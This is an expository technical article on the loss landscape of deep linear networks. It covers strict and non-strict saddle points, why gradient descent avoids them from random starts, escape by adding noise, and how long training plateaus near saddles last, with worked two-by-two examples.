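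Let λ_1 > λ_2 > … be the eigenvalues of Σ. At a critical point where the end-to-end matrix W has rank r, let S be the set of indices of the r eigenvectors that W keeps. In the example with Y = diag(3, 1), W = diag(3, 0) has S = {1} and W = diag(0, 1) has S = {2}. The highest rank W can have is q, the smaller of p and the number of outputs.

The ranks come from removing two weight matrices at a time. Achour and colleagues arrange the matrices in a cycle, with XYᵀ between W_1 and W_N. They call a pair (i, j) with i > j a pivot. Taking W_i and W_j out of the cycle leaves two products, the complementary blocks:

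- the inner block, W_{i−1}⋯W_{j+1};
- the outer block, W_{j−1}⋯W_1 XYᵀ W_N⋯W_{i+1}.

If W_i and W_j are adjacent, the inner block is the identity. If they are the last and first matrices, the outer block is XYᵀ.

At a critical point, both blocks of a pivot have rank at least r. The inner block does because it is a factor of W, which has rank r. The outer block does because multiplying it on both sides by the missing weight matrices gives W XYᵀ W, which equals ΣW at a critical point and has rank r because Σ is invertible. A pivot is *tightened* if at least one of its two blocks has rank exactly r, and a critical point is tightened if all its pivots are.

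To classify a critical point:

1. Find r and S. If S is not {1, …, r}, the point is a strict saddle.
2. If S = {1, …, r} and r = q, the point is a global minimum.
3. If S = {1, …, r} and r < q, check the pivots. If both blocks of some pivot have rank above r, the point is a strict saddle.
4. If there is no such pivot, the point is tightened and is a non-strict saddle.

A network with two matrices has only one pivot, (2, 1). Its blocks are the identity and XYᵀ, and both have rank at least q, so no saddle reaches step 4. This agrees with Kawaguchi's result for N = 2. In a deeper network, the pivot (N, 1) has the blocks W_{N−1}⋯W_2 and XYᵀ. A saddle is therefore strict whenever the product W_{N−1}⋯W_2 has higher rank than W, even if the product's rank is below p. Chitour and co-authors had proved this earlier under further assumptions.

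The test is also correct for Kawaguchi's family at N = 3. For the pivot (2, 1), the inner block is the identity and the outer block is XYᵀW_3, which has positive rank unless W_3 = 0. Achour and colleagues repeat the example in their review of earlier work without excluding N = 3, but their own theorem excludes that case.

### Best fits of a given rank

A saddle can be non-strict only if S = {1, …, r}, meaning that the network has learned the r eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. Its end-to-end matrix then has the lowest loss of any matrix of rank at most r. As with hidden width one, the lowest loss for a projection P of rank r is ½‖Y‖² − ½ trace(PΣ), and the trace is largest when P keeps the top r eigenvectors. Bah and co-authors had already proved in 2022 that every non-strict saddle has the lowest loss possible for its rank.

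The converse is false. For N ≥ 3 and every r below q, Achour and colleagues construct both strict and non-strict saddles whose end-to-end matrix is the best one of rank r. For a given r, the networks at these saddles compute the same function and have the same loss. They differ only in how their weight matrices factor the end-to-end matrix.

The theorem also limits the losses at which non-strict saddles occur. In a network with 10 outputs and no hidden layer narrower than 10, there are 1,024 possible sets S. One gives the global minima, 10 allow non-strict saddles (∅, {1}, {1, 2}, …, {1, …, 9}), and the other 1,013 allow only strict saddles.

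### Why two blocks are enough

When S = {1, …, r}, the network can lower its loss only by raising the rank of W, which means learning an eigenvector it has missed. A change of basis in each hidden layer makes the obstacle visible. Achour and colleagues show that in a suitable basis every middle matrix has the form

diag(I_r, Z_i),

where the identity block I_r carries the r learned directions and Z_i acts on the remaining coordinates. The first and last matrices split in a similar way. The basis change does not affect whether the saddle is strict.

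To learn a new eigenvector, the network needs a path for it through the remaining coordinates of every layer. At a saddle this path is broken. Changing a single matrix cannot repair it, because if it could, the gradient would not be zero. If both blocks of some pivot have rank above r, each block has an intact stretch of path, and changing W_i and W_j by amounts of order ε joins the stretches. The new component of W and the reduction in loss are then both of order ε². If every pivot is tightened, repairing the path requires changing at least three matrices, so the reduction in loss along it is of order ε³ or smaller.

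The changes to W_i and W_j may also disturb the part of W that the network has already learned, which raises the loss at order ε². Achour and colleagues therefore choose the changes so that the second-order effect on the loss is aβ² + cβ, where β is an adjustable multiplier, a ≥ 0 and c ≠ 0. This effect is negative when β is small and has the opposite sign to c, which proves that a saddle with an untightened pivot is strict.

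Proving that tightened saddles are non-strict takes more work, because it requires ruling out every second-order descent direction, including those that send the new eigenvector through coordinates already in use. Achour and colleagues write the second-order change in the loss as a sum of squares and other non-negative terms. Wendin and Altafini give a shorter proof for the case where at least three of the blocks Z_i are zero. In their calculation, sending a new eigenvector through a learned direction adds a term proportional to the difference between the two eigenvalues. This term is positive because every learned eigenvalue is larger than every missing one.

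A point is tightened if at least three of its weight matrices have rank r, because removing any two matrices leaves at least one of the three in a block, and that block then has rank r. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. An example with four two-by-two matrices has W_1 = W_4 = 0, W_2 = diag(0, 1) and W_3 = diag(1, 0). Here r = 0 and only two matrices have rank 0, but W_3W_2 = 0, so changing W_1 and W_4 together has no effect on the output, and the saddle is non-strict.

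### Three two-by-two matrices

The example with X equal to the identity and Y = diag(3, 1) shows all of these cases once the network has three two-by-two matrices. Take this saddle at loss 0.5:

W_3 = diag(3, 0), W_2 = I, W_1 = diag(1, 0).

The network has learned the larger eigenvalue, so S = {1} and r = 1, while q = 2. For the pivot (3, 1), the inner block is I and the outer block is Y, and both have rank 2. The saddle is strict. Setting the lower right entries of W_3 and W_1 to ε gives W = diag(3, ε²) and the loss

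½(1 − ε²)² ≈ 0.5 − ε².

Now replace W_2 by diag(1, 0). The end-to-end matrix and the loss stay the same, but all three matrices have rank one, so the saddle is non-strict. Changing the lower right entries of W_3 and W_1 no longer helps, because the zero in W_2 blocks the path between them. All three entries have to change, which gives W = diag(3, ε³) and the loss

½(1 − ε³)² ≈ 0.5 − ε³.

With ε = 0.1, the loss falls by about 0.01 at the strict saddle and by about 0.001 at the non-strict one.

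This is only one direction, but the full second-order change is short enough to write out. Let a be the change in the lower left entry of W_3, b the change in the upper right entry of W_1, and s the first-order change in the upper left entry of W. At the non-strict saddle the loss changes to second order by

½s² + ½(a − b)² + 4b²,

which is never negative. The coefficient 4 is half the difference between the eigenvalues 9 and 1, and it is the cost of borrowing the learned direction. At the strict saddle, where W_2 = I, the same calculation gives one extra term, −de, where d and e are the changes in the lower right entries of W_3 and W_1. All the negative curvature comes from that term.

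At loss 4.5 the network has learned the eigenvalue 1 and missed the 9. Since S = {2}, every saddle there is strict, whatever the ranks of the matrices. For example, let all three matrices equal diag(0, 1). Each has rank one, so every pivot is tightened, but the ranks matter only if the network has learned the largest eigenvalues. Setting the upper right entry of W_3 to ε and the lower left entry of W_1 to 3ε changes the loss to

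4.5 − 4ε² + 4.5ε⁴.

Here, partly replacing the learned eigenvector with the new one lowers the loss, because the new one has a larger eigenvalue. Wendin and Altafini give a descent direction of this kind for every saddle with S ≠ {1, …, r}. It changes only the first and last matrices, so it works at any depth.

They also point out that a strict saddle can look non-strict when the weights are restricted. If all three matrices must stay diagonal, the off-diagonal changes are unavailable, and the best remaining option is to set the three upper left entries to ε, which lowers the loss by only about 3ε³. For diagonal data, gradient flow keeps diagonal weights diagonal, though a random starting point is almost never diagonal.

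### How rare are the non-strict saddles?

Achour and colleagues found that the optimizer Adam took much longer to leave the neighborhood of a non-strict saddle than that of a strict one. But they expected non-strict saddles to be much rarer, because a saddle is non-strict only if every pivot has a block of the lowest possible rank, r. A single pivot whose two blocks both have rank above r makes the saddle strict. They did not prove a general estimate of how much rarer non-strict saddles are.

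The network in the two-by-two example has 12 weights. At a saddle, at most one of the three matrices is invertible, because if two were, a zero gradient with respect to the third would force G = 0. If the loss is 0.5 and W_2 is invertible, the zero gradient forces the second row of W_3 and the second column of W_1 to be zero. The remaining eight entries must satisfy one equation, that the upper left entry of W is 3, so these saddles form a seven-dimensional set. The count is the same if W_1 or W_3 is the invertible matrix. For a non-strict saddle, W_2 must also have determinant zero, which removes one more dimension.

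| Loss | S | Dimension of the set of critical points | Non-strict saddles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | ∅ | 6 | Only the all-zero point |
| 4.5 | {2} | 7 | None |
| 0.5 | {1} | 7 | Points where all three matrices have rank one (dimension 6) |
| 0 | {1, 2} | 8 | None (global minima) |

A randomly chosen saddle in this network would almost certainly be strict, but the starting weights affect which saddles gradient descent approaches and can make either kind more likely. For very wide networks with a standard random initialization, Simon Du and Wei Hu proved in 2019 that the product W_N⋯W_2 very probably keeps full rank throughout training. Achour and colleagues observe that the pivot (N, 1) is then never tightened at a saddle, so gradient descent does not encounter non-strict saddles.

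Balanced weights have the opposite effect. Weights are balanced if

W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} = W_jW_jᵀ

for every pair of neighboring matrices. It follows that WWᵀ = (W_NW_Nᵀ)ᴺ and that all the weight matrices have the same rank as W. With three or more matrices, every balanced critical point is therefore tightened. Gradient flow preserves balance, so if training starts from balanced weights, every saddle it reaches with S = {1, …, r} is non-strict. Weights that start close to zero are nearly balanced.

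## Whether gradient descent can end at a saddle point

Gradient descent can converge to a saddle point. In the network with two scalar weights, it does so when it starts on the line v = −w and takes small steps, but a random start has zero probability of being on that line. Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016), in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, proved a similar result for strict saddles in general, but their argument fails at non-strict saddles. For networks with three or more weight matrices, there seems to be no general proof that almost every start leads to a global minimum.

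### Why random starts miss strict saddles

Near a critical point, the gradient is approximately the Hessian H times the displacement from that point. A gradient descent step with step size η therefore multiplies the displacement by approximately I − ηH. Along an eigenvector of H with eigenvalue λ, the factor is 1 − ηλ, so for small η the displacement shrinks where λ is positive and grows where λ is negative. A strict saddle has at least one negative eigenvalue, so in this approximation gradient descent moves away from it unless the displacement along every eigenvector with a negative eigenvalue is exactly zero.

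For the network with two scalar weights, one step multiplies v + w by exactly 1 + η(1 − vw) and v − w by exactly 1 − η(1 − vw). From (0.1, −0.099) with η = 0.1, the sum begins at 0.001 and grows by about 10% per step, while the difference shrinks. The path approaches the origin at first, then turns away and moves toward the hyperbola vw = 1.

This calculation applies only near the saddle, while a random start can be anywhere. Lee and colleagues first use the stable manifold theorem, a standard result about dynamical systems, to show that any path that stays close to the saddle forever lies on a smooth surface through it. The surface has one dimension for each eigenvalue of H that is zero or positive. At a strict saddle, it has fewer dimensions than the weight space, so it has measure zero, meaning that it has no volume, just as a line in a plane has no area.

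They then trace this surface backward. A path that converges to the saddle must reach the surface after some number of steps, k, so its start belongs to the set of points that k steps carry onto the surface. To show that this set also has measure zero, Lee and colleagues assume that the gradient satisfies

‖∇L(a) − ∇L(b)‖ ≤ ℓ‖a − b‖

for all weight settings a and b, and that η is less than 1/ℓ. Two different settings then cannot land on the same point after one step. If they did, ‖a − b‖ would equal η‖∇L(a) − ∇L(b)‖, which is at most ηℓ‖a − b‖ and so less than ‖a − b‖. Each step therefore has an inverse, which is also smooth, and a smooth inverse carries sets of measure zero to sets of measure zero. Combining the sets for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on still gives measure zero.

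If the starting point is drawn from any distribution with a density, gradient descent therefore has probability zero of converging to a given strict saddle. The theorem does not cover starting points chosen deliberately, such as the all-zero point.

### From the general theorem to linear networks

Lee and colleagues' theorem does not apply directly to linear networks because it treats one saddle at a time. That is enough for a countable number of saddles, but the saddles of a linear network form continuous families. Panageas and Piliouras (2016), in *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers*, solved this problem by covering all the strict saddles with countably many neighborhoods.

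The loss of a deep linear network also has no finite curvature bound ℓ, because it is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights. For ½(1 − vw)², for example, the second derivative with respect to v is w², which grows without limit as w grows. No positive step size is therefore below 1/ℓ throughout the weight space.

In *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too*, Musat and Boumal (2026) showed that the bound is unnecessary. If I − ηH is invertible at almost every point, tracing a set of measure zero backward gives another set of measure zero. They proved that this condition holds for almost every step size. For linear networks with three or more matrices, it holds for every step size. The determinant of I − ηH is a polynomial in the weights, and it equals 1 when all the weights are zero, because H is zero there. A polynomial that is not zero everywhere is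 zero only on a set of measure zero.

Musat and Boumal's main result concerns line search, which chooses a new step size at every step. The usual method tries a large step first and shrinks it by a fixed factor until the loss falls enough. Two nearby points can get different step sizes, so the update can change abruptly between them, but the stable manifold theorem requires a smooth update. Musat and Boumal changed the method so that when the gradient is small, the search begins from the last accepted step size. If the method converges, its step size eventually stays constant, and the theorem then applies. The earlier steps can use only countably many step sizes, so tracing backward through all the possible sequences shows that the set of starting points that lead to a strict saddle still has measure zero. The result holds for almost every choice of the first trial step.

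*A non-autonomous center-stable set theorem for saddle avoidance in optimization* (2026), by the same two authors, also covers schedules in which the step size η shrinks to zero. Such schedules are harder to analyze because the growth factor 1 + η|λ| along a descent direction approaches 1 as η shrinks.

All these theorems rule out paths that converge to a strict saddle. A path might still approach a family of saddles without converging to any one of them, a possibility that *State-Dependent Lyapunov Analysis of Rank-1 Matrix Factorization* (2026) raises for a related problem. Bah, Rauhut and colleagues (2019) excluded this for gradient flow on linear networks in *Learning deep linear neural networks*, by proving that the flow always converges to a single critical point if XXᵀ is invertible.

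Their proof first shows that the weights stay bounded. The loss never increases along the flow, which bounds the end-to-end matrix W. This alone does not bound the separate weight matrices, since one could grow while another shrinks. But gradient flow keeps the difference

W_{j+1}ᵀW_{j+1} − W_jW_jᵀ

constant for every pair of neighboring matrices. Bah and colleagues use this to show that if any weight matrix became very large, W would too. A theorem of Łojasiewicz then completes the proof, because it guarantees that a bounded gradient-flow path on a polynomial converges to one critical point.

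In *Convergence of stochastic gradient descent for learning linear neural networks*, Nguegnang, Bah and colleagues (2026) proved that stochastic gradient descent converges almost surely to the set of critical points when the loss includes a regularization term. That set contains saddles as well as minima.

### Two weight matrices

For N = 2, these results show that gradient flow converges to a global minimum from almost every starting point, because every saddle is strict.

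Chitour, Liao and Couillet (2018), in *A Geometric Approach of Gradient Descent Algorithms in Linear Neural Networks*, proved this for almost every training set. Bah and colleagues assumed only that XXᵀ is invertible. They showed that when N = 2, all saddles are strict even if the eigenvalues of Σ repeat or XYᵀ lacks full rank. Kawaguchi's assumptions exclude both cases. *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* (2021) extends the conclusion from gradient flow to gradient descent with suitable step sizes.

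### What added noise guarantees

Adding random noise is another way to escape strict saddles, and it works even when training starts exactly at one. In *Escaping From Saddle Points*, Ge, Huang and colleagues (2015) added a random vector of length one to the gradient at every step. The noise almost always has a component along a direction of negative curvature, and the following steps amplify it. They proved that this method gets close to a local minimum in a polynomial number of steps, with high probability. The proof assumes that wherever the gradient is small, either the Hessian has a clearly negative eigenvalue or there is a local minimum nearby. It also assumes that the loss curves upward in every direction around each minimum. Linear networks violate the second assumption because their minima form continuous sets, such as the hyperbola vw = 1.

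Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, did not need the condition on minima. When the gradient is small and no noise has been added recently, their method adds noise by moving the weights to a random point in a small ball around their current position. The points in the ball that would leave gradient descent stuck near the saddle form a thin layer, because if two points lie far enough apart along the direction of most negative curvature, at least one of them escapes. A random point is therefore unlikely to be stuck, and the bound on the number of steps grows only with the fourth power of the logarithm of the number of weights. Du, Lee and colleagues (2017) showed in *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* that escape can take exponentially long without noise.

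Jin and colleagues, for example, factor a symmetric matrix M by minimizing ½‖UUᵀ − M‖². This is the loss of a linear network with two weight matrices that must remain transposes of each other. Their method reaches a global minimum even when it starts at the saddle point U = 0.

For deeper linear networks, the guarantee is too weak to rule out non-strict saddles. It ensures only that the method reaches a point where the gradient has norm at most ε and the Hessian has no eigenvalue below −√(ρε), where ρ limits how fast the Hessian can change. Every non-strict saddle meets these conditions, however small ε is. The method could therefore return the all-zero point of a network with three matrices and still satisfy the guarantee. Noise may still help in practice, but this theorem does not show it.

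### Where the argument fails

At a non-strict saddle, H has no negative eigenvalues. The surface in the stable manifold theorem then has as many dimensions as the weight space, so it need not have measure zero.

Musat and Boumal give the example f(x) = x³, which has a non-strict saddle at x = 0. One step of gradient descent with step size η replaces x with x − 3ηx². If x lies between 0 and 1/(3η), the new value is smaller but still positive, so gradient descent converges to the saddle from every starting point in this interval. With η = 0.1, starting at x = 1 gives 0.7, then 0.553, then 0.461.

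A linear network can behave the same way if its weights must be equal. If three scalar weights all equal x, the loss is ½(1 − x³)², and gradient flow from any negative x converges to x = 0, where the loss is ½. This almost never happens if the weights can vary separately.

### Three scalar weights

Consider the loss

L = ½(1 − w₁w₂w₃)²

and write P for the product w₁w₂w₃. Under gradient flow, each weight w_i changes at the rate (1 − P) times the product of the other two. Multiplying by 2w_i gives

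d(w_i²)/dt = 2P(1 − P),

which is the same for all three weights. The differences between their squares are therefore constant.

If a path converges to the origin, all three squares approach zero, so their differences must have been zero from the start, and the three weights have equal magnitudes throughout. If P is positive, the weights approach a global minimum, where P = 1. If P is negative, the squares shrink to zero and the path converges to the saddle. Apart from the origin, the only starting points that lead to the saddle lie on four half-lines, one for each sign pattern that makes the product negative. These half-lines have measure zero in three-dimensional space.

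Other paths escape, such as the one that starts at (−0.1, 0.2, 0.3). The product P is negative there, so all three squared weights shrink at first. When w₁ reaches zero, w₂² and w₃² are still 0.03 and 0.08, and w₁ keeps increasing because w₂w₃ is positive. P then becomes positive, and all three weights grow until P reaches 1.

The calculation also covers the strict saddles of this network, because every saddle has at least two weights equal to zero. Gradient flow can converge to such a point only if those two weights began with equal magnitudes. If the three starting magnitudes are all different, gradient flow converges to a global minimum. The same proof works for a chain of any number of scalar weights.

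For matrices, gradient flow keeps ‖W_i‖² − ‖W_j‖² constant. It can therefore reach a saddle where W_i and W_j are both zero only if the two matrices started with equal norms. So from almost every starting point, gradient flow cannot reach the all-zero point or any other point in Kawaguchi's family. Gradient descent with finite steps conserves these differences only approximately, so the argument does not extend to it directly.

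Non-strict saddles can also occur where none of the matrices is zero. In the two-by-two example with three matrices and Y = diag(3, 1), they occur at loss 0.5 when all the matrices have rank one. At such a point W_2ᵀW_2 − W_1W_1ᵀ is a difference of two matrices of rank one, and its determinant cannot be positive. The same is true of W_3ᵀW_3 − W_2W_2ᵀ. If either determinant is positive at the start, the flow cannot reach these saddles, but if both are negative, this test does not rule out reaching them.

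### Blowing up a saddle

Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg (2026), in *Avoidance of non-strict saddle points by blow-up*, developed a method that does not rely on conserved quantities. It describes a point near the saddle by its distance r from the saddle and its direction u, a vector of length one. Close to the saddle, the loss differs from its value there by approximately

r^k p(u),

where k is the lowest order at which the loss changes. For three scalar weights at the origin, k = 3 and p(u) = −u₁u₂u₃.

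Under gradient flow, r changes at a rate of about −k r^{k−1} p(u), while u changes at a rate of about −r^{k−2} ∇p(u). When k is at least 3, both rates are so small near the saddle that the usual linearization contains no information. Dividing both by r^{k−2} changes the speed of the motion but not its route, and gives

dr/ds ≈ −k r p(u),  du/ds ≈ −∇p(u).

The single point at r = 0 is now a sphere of directions. On this sphere, u moves downhill on p. The path moves toward the saddle while p(u) is positive and away from it while p(u) is negative. The directions where u can come to rest are the critical points of p, and the stable manifold theorem can be applied at each of them.

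A saddle is *weakly strict* if, at every critical point of p where p is zero or positive, p curves downward in some direction along the sphere. A path that moves toward the saddle along the direction of such a critical point is unstable, since a small sideways displacement grows. A weakly strict saddle is *tamed* if the critical points of p are isolated. Every strict saddle is weakly strict.

With three scalar weights, p has 14 critical points. Four are maxima, which lie on the four half-lines that lead to the origin. Six lie on the coordinate axes, where p is zero and curves downward in some directions. The other four are minima, which are the directions of escape. The origin is therefore weakly strict and tamed. For x³, the sphere is only the two points +1 and −1. A path approaching from the positive side cannot turn sideways, so the saddle is not weakly strict.

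Achour, Hryniewicz and Westdickenberg proved that, from almost every starting point, the path does not converge to a tamed weakly strict saddle, even if such saddles form a continuous family (Theorem 1.3). Their stronger Theorem 1.6 applies to analytic functions, which include all polynomials. It concerns a connected, bounded set of tamed weakly strict saddles that is separate from all other critical points. Almost no path, convergent or not, comes arbitrarily close to such a set.

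Most linear networks are not tamed at the origin. For example, with four scalar weights, p(u) = −u₁u₂u₃u₄ has circles of critical points, since its gradient is zero whenever two components of u are zero. The three authors conjecture that the results hold even when the saddles are not tamed (Conjecture 1.7). No proof or counterexample seems to have appeared by December 2026.

Their Proposition 1.8 connects the conjecture to linear networks by stating that a saddle is weakly strict whenever exactly k of its weight matrices are zero. Together with the conjecture, this would show that gradient flow almost never converges to such a saddle. But the proof uses a lemma that requires that the second derivatives of p along the sphere not all be zero, and they do not check this condition. With four scalar weights, the condition fails in the direction (1, 0, 0, 0). Near that direction p is approximately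 −u₂u₃u₄, so all its second derivatives are zero there and p has no downward curvature. The origin is then not weakly strict under the paper's own definition, although all four weights are zero and k = 4.

This error matters little for gradient flow on linear networks. Every saddle in Proposition 1.8 has at least two zero matrices, so the constant norm differences already rule out convergence to it from almost every starting point.

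At some of the saddles that those differences leave open, the network has already learned an eigenvector, and the conjecture cannot exclude these saddles either. At such a saddle W is not zero, and rescaling a single weight matrix changes the loss at second order, so k = 2 and p(u) = ½uᵀHu. If the saddle is non-strict, H has a zero eigenvalue and no negative ones. Along the corresponding eigenvector of H, p has its minimum value, zero, so it cannot curve downward there, and the saddle is not weakly strict.

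### The remaining gap

Bah and colleagues proved the most general result for deeper networks. From almost every starting point, gradient flow converges to a critical point at which W has the lowest loss of any matrix of its rank. This is because any other critical point is a strict saddle, and gradient flow avoids strict saddles from almost every starting point. The rank of W can depend on the starting point, and the theorem does not guarantee that it is as high as the network allows.

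In the two-by-two example with three matrices, the possible losses are 5, 4.5, 0.5 and 0. The theorem rules out 4.5 for almost every start, because diag(0, 1) is not the best matrix of rank one. It does not rule out 5, because zero is the best matrix of rank zero, being the only one. But the only non-strict saddle with loss 5 is the all-zero point, which the constant norm differences exclude. Almost every start therefore ends at a global minimum or at a non-strict saddle with loss 0.5. The theorem does not establish whether the starts that lead to loss 0.5 have measure zero.

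Diagonal weights stay diagonal under gradient flow here, and each of the two diagonal positions behaves as a separate chain of three scalar weights, so almost every diagonal start reaches loss zero. This suggests that almost every start in general does too, but it doesn't prove it, because a random start is almost never diagonal.

Chitour and colleagues conjectured in 2018 that, for networks of any depth and almost every training set, almost every starting point leads to a global minimum. *Convergence of gradient descent for learning linear neural networks* makes a similar conjecture for gradient descent and notes that an analysis based on strict saddles cannot prove it. In November 2025, Wendin and Altafini still wrote that gradient methods might, in principle, fail to avoid non-strict saddles.

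## How long gradient descent stays near a saddle point

Even when gradient descent is certain to leave a saddle point, it can take too long to do so. The theorems on random starting points do not bound the number of steps, and a training run on a long plateau can look as if it has reached a minimum. The time needed to leave depends mainly on how many weight matrices start out small and how small they are.

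### The waiting time for equal weights

Take a network of N scalar weights with the loss ½(1 − w₁⋯w_N)², and start every weight at the same small positive number ε. Under gradient flow the weights stay equal, and their common value w changes at the rate

dw/dt = (1 − w^N) w^{N−1}.

While w is small, the first factor is close to 1, so dw/dt ≈ w^{N−1}. With two weights this gives exponential growth, w = ε exp(t), which takes log(1/ε) time units to reach 1. With three or more weights, integrating gives a waiting time of

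(ε^{−(N−2)} − 1)/(N − 2).

| Number of weights | Waiting time | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | log(1/ε) | 2.3 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 1/ε − 1 | 9 | 99 |
| 5 | (1/ε³ − 1)/3 | 333 | 333,333 |

Gradient descent with a small step size η takes roughly t/η steps to cover t time units. With η = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, that is about 23 steps for two weights and 3,330 for five. The approximation leaves out the factor 1 − w^N, which slows the weights as they approach 1, but most of the time has passed by then. With five weights, growing from 0.1 to 0.2 takes 292 of the 333 time units.

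The deeper networks are slower partly because five weights of 0.1 have a much smaller product than two. If the product instead starts at 0.001 in every network, the deeper ones are still slower, with waits of 3.5, 9 and 21 time units.

If only r of the weights start at ε and the others start at 1, the large weights barely move at first, because their gradients have all r small weights as factors. The small weights therefore grow at a rate of about w^{r−1}, and the same formulas apply with r in place of N. For example, a network of 50 weights with only two small ones stays near the saddle point about as long as a network of two small weights.

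In this scalar network, a critical point with exactly two zero weights is a strict saddle, and one with three or more is a non-strict saddle. Making the starting displacement from a strict saddle ten times smaller adds a fixed amount to the time gradient descent stays near it. For a non-strict saddle with five zero weights, the same reduction makes that time about 1,000 times longer.

### Two blocked matrices or five

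Achour and colleagues compared strict and non-strict saddles in networks with five weight matrices, 10 inputs, 4 outputs and hidden layers of width 10. They drew 100 training inputs and their targets independently from Gaussian distributions. They then used Adam to train 10,000 networks from points near a strict saddle and 10,000 from points near a non-strict one. Adam adjusts the step for each weight according to the recent size of its gradient.

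At both kinds of saddle, the network had learned the top two eigenvectors but not the third. At the strict saddles, the three middle matrices were identity matrices, so only the first and last matrices kept the network from representing another eigenvector. At the non-strict saddles, all five matrices did. Each run started at a random point displaced from the saddle by about 10% of the saddle's norm. Achour and colleagues counted a run as escaped once its loss had fallen halfway to the value it would have after the network learned the third eigenvector.

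Adam left the strict saddles quickly, but in most runs it needed many more epochs (passes through the training data) to leave the non-strict ones. The published histograms of escape times don't include averages, so the difference is hard to quantify. The comparison is also slightly uneven because the non-strict runs started closer to their saddles in absolute terms, which would by itself lengthen the escape. Each matrix was displaced in proportion to its norm, and the middle matrices had norm √2 at the non-strict saddles and √10 at the strict ones.

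The scalar calculation predicts that the time spent near the saddle grows logarithmically in 1/ε with two small weights and in proportion to 1/ε³ with five. This agrees with the direction of the result, but the calculation describes gradient flow, not Adam. In slides from March 2025, Achour and colleagues still listed the time needed to escape non-strict saddles as an open question.

### Exponential time in depth

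Gradient descent can also be slow from ordinary random starting points. Shamir (2018), in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, studied networks of N scalar weights where the loss is a fixed function of the product P of the weights. One example is (P + 1)², which is minimized at P = −1.

The first theorem concerns Xavier initialization, a common method that draws each weight from a distribution with mean zero and variance 1/d, where d is the width, so scalar weights have variance 1. Shamir proved that the number of steps gradient descent then needs to get close to the minimum grows exponentially with depth, except with a probability that shrinks exponentially with depth. The theorem allows step sizes that grow exponentially with depth, so larger steps do not help much.

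This happens because the product of many such weights is usually tiny. A Gaussian weight with variance 1 has an average magnitude of about 0.8, so the product of 50 of them has an average magnitude of about 0.00001. The gradients are similarly small, which makes every step small.

In Shamir's second theorem, every weight starts within N^{−c} of 1 for some positive constant c, and their product P starts between two positive constants. This start is far from any saddle, but P has to become negative to reach −1. All the weights shrink together, and by the time 50 weights have fallen to 0.7, their product is about 0.00000002. Progress almost stops until one weight crosses zero, after which the others grow again. If the weights started exactly equal, gradient flow would converge to the saddle at the origin. With nearly equal weights, it passes very close to the origin, and Shamir proved that gradient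 descent also takes exponentially many steps from this start.

These results are nearly as strong as possible, because for squared loss and similar starting points, the number of steps needed is at most exponential in N, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent.

To see whether wider networks behave the same way, Shamir trained networks of 25-by-25 matrices to produce the target −I, the negative of the identity matrix. The depth ranged from 2 to 8, with 50 runs for each depth and initialization and a step size of 0.001. Each run stopped when the loss fell below 0.1 or after a billion steps. There were three kinds of starting point:

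- With Xavier initialization, the number of steps appeared to grow exponentially with depth.
- Starting each matrix at the identity plus Gaussian noise of variance 1/(25N)² gave the same pattern.
- Starting at the identity plus larger noise, of variance 1/(25N), did not.

Shamir's explanation is that a single number cannot change sign without passing through zero, whereas a matrix can usually go around any particular point. Enough noise seems to let gradient descent do this. In additional experiments with other loss functions, exponential times were not particularly common. The theorem rules out a general guarantee of fast convergence that includes width one, but not a guarantee that assumes wider layers or a different initialization.

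### A chain of strict saddles

Gradient descent can also take exponentially long if it has to pass many strict saddles. Du and colleagues constructed a function of d variables with d saddles along the way to a minimum. They proved that gradient descent started at a random point in the cube [−1, 1]^d is, with probability one, still far from every local minimum after a number of steps exponential in d.

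Two variables are enough to show how the delay builds up. Near the first saddle, the function is

ay² − bx², with a > b > 0.

Gradient descent leaves the first saddle along x while y shrinks toward zero. At the second saddle, the only way down is along y, which takes longer to grow because it is now tiny. The total time to leave the second saddle is at least 1 + a/b times the time to leave the first, and each further saddle multiplies this lower bound by the same factor. In the proof, a/b is about 2.7, so the total time to leave the tenth saddle is more than 100,000 times the time to leave the first.

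Adding noise prevents this, because a random displacement near each saddle restores a reasonable starting value for y. Gradient descent then reaches a minimum in a polynomial number of steps. In simulations with 5 and 10 variables, each plateau was longer than the previous one by a constant factor without noise, but the plateaus stayed about equally long with noise. Zuo (2020) argued in *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time* that exponential delays can occur even with two variables.

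Du and colleagues built their function from quadratic pieces joined by smooth curves, and it is not the loss of a neural network. They noted that gradient descent may do much better on functions with a special structure. Linear networks have such a structure, and it changes how the times gradient descent spends near successive saddles combine.

### Learning in steps

Small starting weights often lead a linear network past several saddles, which produces the plateaus and sudden drops that Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli described in 2014. The example with X equal to the identity and Y = diag(3, 1) shows why the drops come at different times. Start every weight matrix at ε times the two-by-two identity matrix. Each diagonal position is then a separate chain of scalar weights with its own target s, which is 3 or 1. Its weights grow at the rate

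dw/dt = (s − w^N) w^{N−1},

so at first the position with target 3 grows three times as fast as the other from the same value.

With two matrices and ε = 0.01, the network learns the singular value 3 after about 1.7 time units and the singular value 1 after about 4.6. The loss stays near 5, drops to about 0.5, and then drops to zero. With three matrices, these times are about 33 and 99, so the plateau at loss 0.5 lasts about 66 time units instead of 3. During that plateau, all three matrices are close to rank one, so the network is near one of the non-strict saddles.

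The weights for the singular value 1 grow from the beginning, even while the network is learning the singular value 3, so the waits do not multiply as they do in the chain built by Du and colleagues. The smallest singular value therefore determines the total time, and adding larger ones adds stages of learning but no delay.

Depth also makes the separate steps easier to see. In 2019, Daniel Gissin and co-authors proved for a simplified linear network that learning one component at a time requires exponentially small starting weights with two layers, but only polynomially small ones with three or more.

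In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep Linear Networks* (2021), Jacot, Ged and colleagues conjectured that stepwise learning happens in general when the random starting weights are small enough. Gradient flow would then pass near a series of saddles of increasing rank until it reached a global minimum. When they trained a network with four matrices and hidden width 100 to fit a 10-by-10 matrix of rank three, the loss showed three plateaus.

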